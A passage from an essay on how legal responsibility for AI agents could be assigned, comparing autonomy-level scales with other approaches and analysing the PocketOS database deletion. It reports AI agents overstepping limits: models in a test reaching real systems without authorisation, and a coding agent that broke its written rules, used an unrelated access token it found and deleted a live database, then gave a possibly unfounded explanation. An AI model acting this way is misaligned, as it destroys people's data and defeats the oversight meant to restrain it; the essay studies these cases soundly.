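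The formula also describes an average over many decisions, but a court usually has to judge one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for a single past interaction. These depend partly on the system's reliability and on probabilities in its environment, so a court would still need good records of how the agent normally performed.

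The formula's biggest limitation for deployers is that it divides influence between the supervisor and the machine and leaves out the retailer. If the clerk's share is 8%, assigning the other 92% to the software doesn't help a customer. The retailer chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided how many cases the clerk would see. The measure could help a clerk show that the approval step was a formality, and Douer and Meyer hope it will protect people from unfair blame, but it doesn't show how much the retailer should pay.

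### When the official level is wrong

Even a perfect method would have to deal with autonomy levels that change without any record. The most familiar example is a person approving actions without reading them. A log might show that the clerk approved a $400 payment at 10:14, but not whether the clerk opened the courier's notice. Timings help a little, because a clerk who approved 50 payments in two minutes didn't read them. But the log would show nothing unusual if the clerk approved one a minute while watching a film.

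Permissions also tend to grow. The retailer may set up an agent in January that can only refund purchases. By June it can also issue store credit, change delivery addresses and read customers' loyalty accounts, because each addition saved somebody an hour a week. The clerk still approves payments above $200, so the agent stays at level 4, but it can now do more without asking.

The level is even harder to determine when agents use other agents. In two of the applications in Cihon and colleagues' pilot, one agent consulted a person but the agents that carried out the work didn't. Someone who looked only at the first agent would conclude that a human was in charge. Feng and colleagues' definition causes a related problem, because it allows an agent's user to be another AI. If the retailer replaces its clerk with a second agent that approves the refund agent's payments, the refund agent could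 still count as level 4 because it has an approver, even though no person sees the payments. A law would have to specify that only people count as users.

An agent's actual limits can differ from the ones its operators think they set. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Some of Anthropic's most powerful models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anyone who had graded those models' autonomy from the test plan would have missed their internet access.

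An agent may also get past a limit that does exist. When the coding agent at PocketOS had trouble with its credentials, it continued by using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A setting records what somebody allowed, which may differ from what the agent does.

If a refund agent found a way to send a $400 payment without the required approval, it could be classed at level 4, based on the supervision the retailer chose, or at level 5, based on the supervision the payment actually received. The retailer's choice seems the right basis for judging whether it was careless, but the actual supervision matters more to the customer. Under a rule that lowers the deployer's liability as autonomy rises, choosing level 5 would let the retailer pay less because its safeguard had failed. California's AB 316 rules out the agent's independence as a defence, but a statute that used levels would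 have to specify whether they referred to chosen or actual supervision.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Relevant to the deployer's responsibility? | Do assessors agree? | Hard to manipulate? | Can a court establish it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE driving level | Partly; it shows who was meant to watch | On the declared level, yes | No; the manufacturer can aim low | Yes, with the design documents and the car's records |
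| Code inspection | Partly; it shows permissions but not how people used them | Fairly well on consultation, poorly on actions | Partly; settings can mislead | Yes, if someone kept the right version |
| Test of how much help the agent needs | Only alongside the help it got | Untested | Partly; the tasks and pass mark matter | Only if the same agent is still available |
| Four separate dimensions | Yes, but with no way to combine them | Untested | Partly; the answer depends on how one describes the agent's tools and surroundings | Partly; the profile may have changed |
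| Human intervention rate | Weakly; a low rate has several explanations | Yes, with a shared definition | No | Yes, with complete logs |
| AI scoring of real use | Partly; it covers both autonomy and risk | Only partly checked | Unclear | Partly; supervision elsewhere is invisible |
| Entropy measure | For the supervisor, not the deployer | Yes, if they accept the same data | No; random overrides raise the score | Only with good records of past performance |

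No method meets all four requirements well, and the figures that are easiest to establish tend to be the least informative. Anyone can count interventions, but the count is weak evidence of whether the clerk was paying attention. The four-dimension profile comes closest to measuring what matters, but it depends heavily on judgement.

A lawyer might object that an autonomy level does not need to be more exact than other judgments courts make. Courts decide every day whether someone took reasonable care, which no instrument can measure. The Florida jury that put 33% of the fault on Tesla had no formula for it either.

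Autonomy doesn't need to be measured precisely if a court treats the level as one piece of evidence among many. A judge who learns that an expert rated the agent at level 4 can also ask how many cases the clerk overseeing it had each day, and give the rating little weight if the answer is 600. The measurement must be more precise if the level alone determines who pays. The law on careless driving works tolerably well even though the offence is vague, but a speed limit would be useless if two cameras often disagreed about how fast a car was going.

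How much a disagreement matters also depends on the rule. Suppose a leak causes $100,000 of harm, and experts can't agree whether the agent was at level 4 or level 5. If responsibility moves from the retailer to the software company at level 5, the whole $100,000 depends on the answer. If the retailer's share falls by 20 percentage points at each level, only $20,000 does. But the gradual rule has four boundaries instead of one, so more cases would involve a dispute over the level. If raters agreed about as often as those in Cihon and colleagues' pilot, either rule would lead to many disputes.

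Researchers could collect better evidence on agreement between assessors fairly cheaply. They could give several independent assessors the code, settings and logs from 50 real deployments and see how often they chose the same autonomy level. They could then tell half of the assessors that they were working for the deployer and half that they were working for the victim. If the two groups' ratings differed, a legislature would have reason to expect opposing experts to disagree in court.

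## What could responsibility follow instead of a single level?

A court or regulator could look directly at the facts an autonomy level stands in for, such as how closely the retailer controlled its refund agent and how much harm the agent could do. The alternatives differ mainly in what somebody would have to establish, and whether they could establish it before anyone lost money.

### Control over the harmful step

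Responsibility could most obviously follow control, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that autonomous systems can break the link between the two. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes the difficulty for accident law. Courts can usually decide who is responsible if the user closely controlled what the system produced, or if the developer could foresee how people would use it and what might go wrong. An agent that plans its own steps can weaken both the user's control and the developer's ability to foresee these things.

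That objection is serious if control means choosing the particular action, but much weaker if control includes deciding which actions are possible. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a public department in India whose agent may refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. The agent acts on a malicious instruction and pays someone with no right to the money. Nobody at the department chose that payment, but the department set the limit and could also have restricted who could receive money or required approval above a smaller sum.

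A court using this test would have to identify the step that caused the harm and find out who could have stopped it and how easily. Brinsa describes a case in which an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, the software company has set it to send messages without confirmation, and the agent sends out private information. The employee did nothing wrong by asking for a draft. Either company could have prevented the leak by changing one setting.

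This seems the fairest way to divide a large loss between companies, but it works poorly for a $400 refund, because finding out who controlled what would cost far more than the refund.

### The decision to run an agent unsupervised

A court could instead judge the retailer's choice of level. It would ask what the retailer knew when it switched off the clerk's approval, what approval would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented, and whether the retailer reconsidered as the results came in. No expert would have to place the agent on a general scale, because the court could identify the choice from the fact that payments above $200 needed approval until Monday and didn't afterwards.

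After a leak, any missing safeguard looks obvious in hindsight. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and suggests that companies document their risk controls. A dated note of the test results behind a decision would help a careful retailer defend it. Some retailers never make a deliberate decision, because they leave the default settings alone or add permissions one at a time. A court should judge that failure to decide too, or deployers could use it as a defence.

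### How bad the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it

Responsibility could also depend on the possible harm. For example, Logue proposes making both manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries, no matter how careful they were.

Whether a mistake can be undone matters as well as how severe it is. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused refund the next morning, but nobody can take back a customer's home address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. A sensible rule might therefore let the same agent refuse refunds by itself but require a person to approve any email containing personal details.

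Someone would have to establish the worst harm that was reasonably likely, who could reverse it, how quickly and at what cost. They could do most of this before the agent started work, but the answers would depend on other companies' systems. For example, deleting a file is a minor mistake if the storage company keeps a copy for two days, but it could be a disaster if the company doesn't.

### Letting accountability limit autonomy

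Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil have made reversibility part of a procedure for deciding how much freedom an agent should have. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission*, gives each system an Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5), which describes what it could do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5), which describes what the company permits.

| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do |
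|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for each task | Carry out that one task |
| A2, "instructions on" | Make the decisions and act on them | Give advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Act, if a person approves, the step is reversible or there is a way to limit the damage |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand | Work towards the goals, including by irreversible steps |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within them |

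Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the autonomy level, so a C4 system can't go above A4. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system or not use it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is capable of C3 work but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

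The framework also limits an agent's autonomy to what the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Under a falling rule, the retailer chooses how autonomous its agent will be, and its responsibility shrinks as that autonomy increases. The cap reverses this order, so the retailer decides what it is willing to answer for before it sets the agent's autonomy. If it would not answer for a $400 payment that nobody checked, it should not let the agent make one.

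This seems the right order for a company to think in, but it can't replace a liability rule, because the company decides which risks are acceptable and its customers have no say. The cap also works only if a court will make the company pay for the harm it has accepted accountability for. If the law excused deployers at the top level, accepting accountability there would cost the retailer almost nothing, and the cap wouldn't restrain any company.

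It is also unclear how consistently reviewers would apply the levels, a question Zheng and colleagues leave for later work. Their example of reversible action is a coding agent that saves changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions. They contrast it with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant. But whether a coding agent's mistakes are reversible depends on what else it can access.

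### Three kinds of risk

Responsibility could also depend on the kind of risk an AI system creates, rather than on its level of autonomy. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, the legal scholars Beckers and Teubner (2023) restate their 2021 book's proposal for three liability regimes, each with its own conditions.

The first covers what García-Micó, in a review of the book, calls the autonomy risk, which arises when someone delegates a task to software that has to make decisions. In one example, a Hong Kong investor sued a broker for $23 million over losses made by a computer that traded on its own predictions. The court would have to find that the broker delegated a task requiring autonomous decisions, that the computer acted wrongfully in a way no programmer could foresee or explain, that this breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused the loss. The broker would then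 be liable as if the computer were its human agent. Beckers and Teubner would make the party that delegates the task, which they call the user or operator, exclusively liable for the risk of delegation, although manufacturers would still face product liability for defects.

Association risk arises when people and software work so closely together that nobody can tell which of them went wrong. Beckers and Teubner adapt the story of the Panama Papers, in which journalists used software to sort a huge leak of documents about offshore companies. In their version, the journalists falsely accuse someone, although the software worked as intended and they checked its output properly. The victim would have to show only that the joint decision was unlawful and caused the harm. The victim could then sue the company at the centre of the network, usually the software's producer. That company could recover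 part of the money from the others according to how much they benefited and how much control they had.

The last regime is for interconnectivity risk, where many programs react to each other and no single one is responsible for the result. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs on the American stock market amplified each other's behaviour. Under this regime, a fund would compensate victims if the programs had together broken a legal duty, and firms in the industry would pay into it according to their market share. A regulator could also order the firms to slow their programs down. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, also propose a fund because existing liability law sometimes can't assign responsibility.

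Beckers and Teubner think any single rule would fail in at least one of these situations. Strict operator liability would hold operators responsible for risks that programmers or a whole industry created. Making each program a legal person would not help a victim who couldn't tell which of a thousand programs to sue.

Under their scheme, a retailer can bear more responsibility for refunds at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale than at level 2, the reverse of a rule that lowers the deployer's responsibility as autonomy rises. At level 5, the retailer has delegated the decision, so it alone is responsible. At level 2, the clerk and the agent may have worked out the decision together. If nobody can separate their contributions, the software company is probably the main party held responsible.

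A retailer might benefit from keeping bad records, because the second regime applies when nobody can tell who made the mistake. A court could prevent this by holding the missing records against whoever should have kept them. The first regime requires the law to treat software as capable of doing wrong on someone's behalf. Beckers and Teubner believe courts could grant it this limited status, as they once did for some associations of people. That would be a large step in most countries, even though the software would not have to own anything or pay anyone.

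### Permission in advance, and insurance

A regulator could settle responsibility before anyone uses an agent, as Britain plans to do for self-driving cars. To approve the agent, it would have to find that the agent was safe enough for a stated purpose and that a named company could pay for its mistakes. After an accident, a court would mainly need to know whether the deployer had stayed within the terms of the approval. Advance approval is practical for a few models of car, but a retailer may change its agent's tools every month. It makes more sense for a few dangerous uses, such as prescribing drugs, than for ordinary office work.

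Under compulsory insurance, which Interface also suggested, the victim has less to prove and needs to show only that an insured agent caused a covered loss. The insurer still has to find out who could have prevented the harm before it can recover what it paid, but the victim doesn't have to wait for that.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) compares insurance with two other arrangements. In one, the agent's human creator or operator, its "sponsor", is fully liable. In the other, the agent itself deposits cryptocurrency to cover possible damage. The paper recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually to insurance and deposits. It objects that full liability would lead sponsors to keep their agents under tight control, but tight control seems like an advantage for customers whose bank details the agent can read.

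A flat premium, like a flat subscription fee, charges every customer the same no matter how they run their agent, so insurers would have to ask customers how they run their agents and occasionally check the answers.

| What responsibility follows | What someone has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the harmful step | Who could have stopped it, and how easily | Expensive to investigate |
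| The choice of level | What the deployer knew, and what supervision would have cost | Hindsight |
| Severity and reversibility | The worst likely harm, and who could undo it | Depends on other companies' systems |
| The kind of risk | Whether the software decided, a person and software decided together, or many programs interacted | Bad records can change the answer |
| Prior authorisation | That the system is safe enough for a stated use, and that someone can pay | Agents change too often |
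| Compulsory insurance | That an insured agent caused the loss; later, who could have prevented it | Flat premiums reward carelessness |

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The loss of PocketOS's database is a good test of these ideas because several companies could have prevented it, and two of them have published their own accounts.

PocketOS makes the software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, says the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when its credentials failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company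 that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a key that lets software act on an account, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume.

The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to delete the backups too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

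Railway recovered the data that weekend. Crane said Railway's chief executive restored it within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Restoring the data reversed the deletion but could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This explanation, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent sent the command, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

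Crane and Railway disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane says that nothing warned the company the token could also delete live data, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some that worked in only one environment, but admits that the process didn't make it obvious which to choose.

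Railway also had a safeguard that didn't cover this command. It kept data for 48 hours when a person deleted a volume through its website, but deleted the data immediately when a program sent the same instruction directly. Railway already had reason to know how dangerous this was. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) describes personally deleting the wrong production volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed that the direct route "bypasses this safeguard". The same gap could therefore destroy a company's data without an autonomous agent. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

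### Which level, and whose agent?

PocketOS was the deployer, and someone there was presumably also the user. Anthropic developed the model, and Cursor developed the software that turned it into an agent. Railway neither developed nor deployed the agent, so a rule that divides responsibility between developers and deployers would leave it out. PocketOS was also a victim, along with the rental firms and their customers.

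The official level is harder to establish. Docker's *YOLO Mode* describes an auto-run setting in Cursor that lets its agent execute commands without asking, but Crane doesn't say whether it was on. The written rules required the agent to ask before certain destructive commands, which suggests level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Nobody seems to have approved this command, so in practice the agent ran at level 5.

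Separating capability from permission helps here, but permission includes both the agent's written instructions and the access it actually has. As Brinsa points out, the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. An ExxonMobil-style review based on the instructions might have rated the agent A3 and treated its mistakes in the staging copy as easy to reverse. To see the danger, the reviewers would have had to find a token that PocketOS didn't understand.

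### Five verdicts

Suppose the rental firms lost $50,000 that Saturday and claim it from PocketOS, and their contracts don't limit the claim. With the percentages from the refund example, the deployer would pay 80% of the loss at level 4 and 20% at level 5 under a falling rule, 100% at both levels under a flat rule, and 100% at level 4 and 150% at level 5 under a rising rule. Under the threshold rule, the developer would pay the whole loss at level 5.

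| Rule | PocketOS pays at level 4 | PocketOS pays at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Flat | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Rising | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Threshold | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Actual control | A share, depending on the evidence | A share, probably larger if PocketOS had switched off approvals |

Under the falling rule, PocketOS would pay $30,000 less if it proved that it had let the agent run commands without asking. Under the threshold rule, it would pay nothing, and Cursor and Anthropic would then have to argue about which of them was "the developer". Both rules would reward a company for showing that it supervised its agent less, which is hard to justify.

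The rising rule avoids this, but the extra $25,000 is hard to justify. The best reason for charging more than the harm is that victims often fail to trace the harm to its source, but here everyone knew by Saturday what had happened. The flat rule gives the rental firms a clear claim against PocketOS, the company they paid to look after their bookings. But by itself, it leaves PocketOS with the whole bill for a loss that Railway could also have prevented.

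A rule based on actual control deals with this better. A narrower token would have stopped the command, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. Either change would have been enough, so each choice scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Railway's precaution probably took less effort, since one change protected every customer. PocketOS could also have taken an easy precaution. A company that lets an agent search its files ought to check what keys are in them. Cursor's share would depend on why the guardrails it advertised against destructive commands didn't stop this one, and Anthropic's on what it knew about how often its model ignored such instructions. The published accounts don't settle either point.

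Crane accepts part of this. In comments quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he says PocketOS's mistake was having a production key on its computer, but he compares the vendors' missing safeguards to airbags that a driver paid for but that don't exist. The comparison supports a claim by PocketOS against its suppliers, but not a defence against the rental firms, which were more like passengers and had bought nothing from Cursor or Railway.

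The control rule is hard to apply here because two companies involved disagree about what the tokens could do, and nobody has published the agent's settings. A rental firm that lost one Saturday's trade could not afford to investigate this. It would be better off if PocketOS or its insurer paid it first and then argued with Railway and Cursor about who could have stopped the command.

### What a level could still do

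An agent's autonomy level might still be useful as evidence of how much care its deployer owed. If a company ran an agent at level 5, a court could expect it to have tested the agent more beforehand, limited its access more tightly and made more of its actions reversible than if a person approved each step. The company could answer that less care was needed because its agent only sent meeting reminders.

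Levels could also trigger duties to keep records. A law might require any deployer whose agent can act without approval to log the agent's commands, the credentials it used, and the approval settings at the time. Mistakes about the level would do much less harm under this rule than under a liability rule. If a regulator wrongly puts a refund agent at level 5 instead of level 4, the retailer stores some logs it didn't need. At PocketOS, a record of the approval setting would have shown whether anyone had a chance to stop the command.
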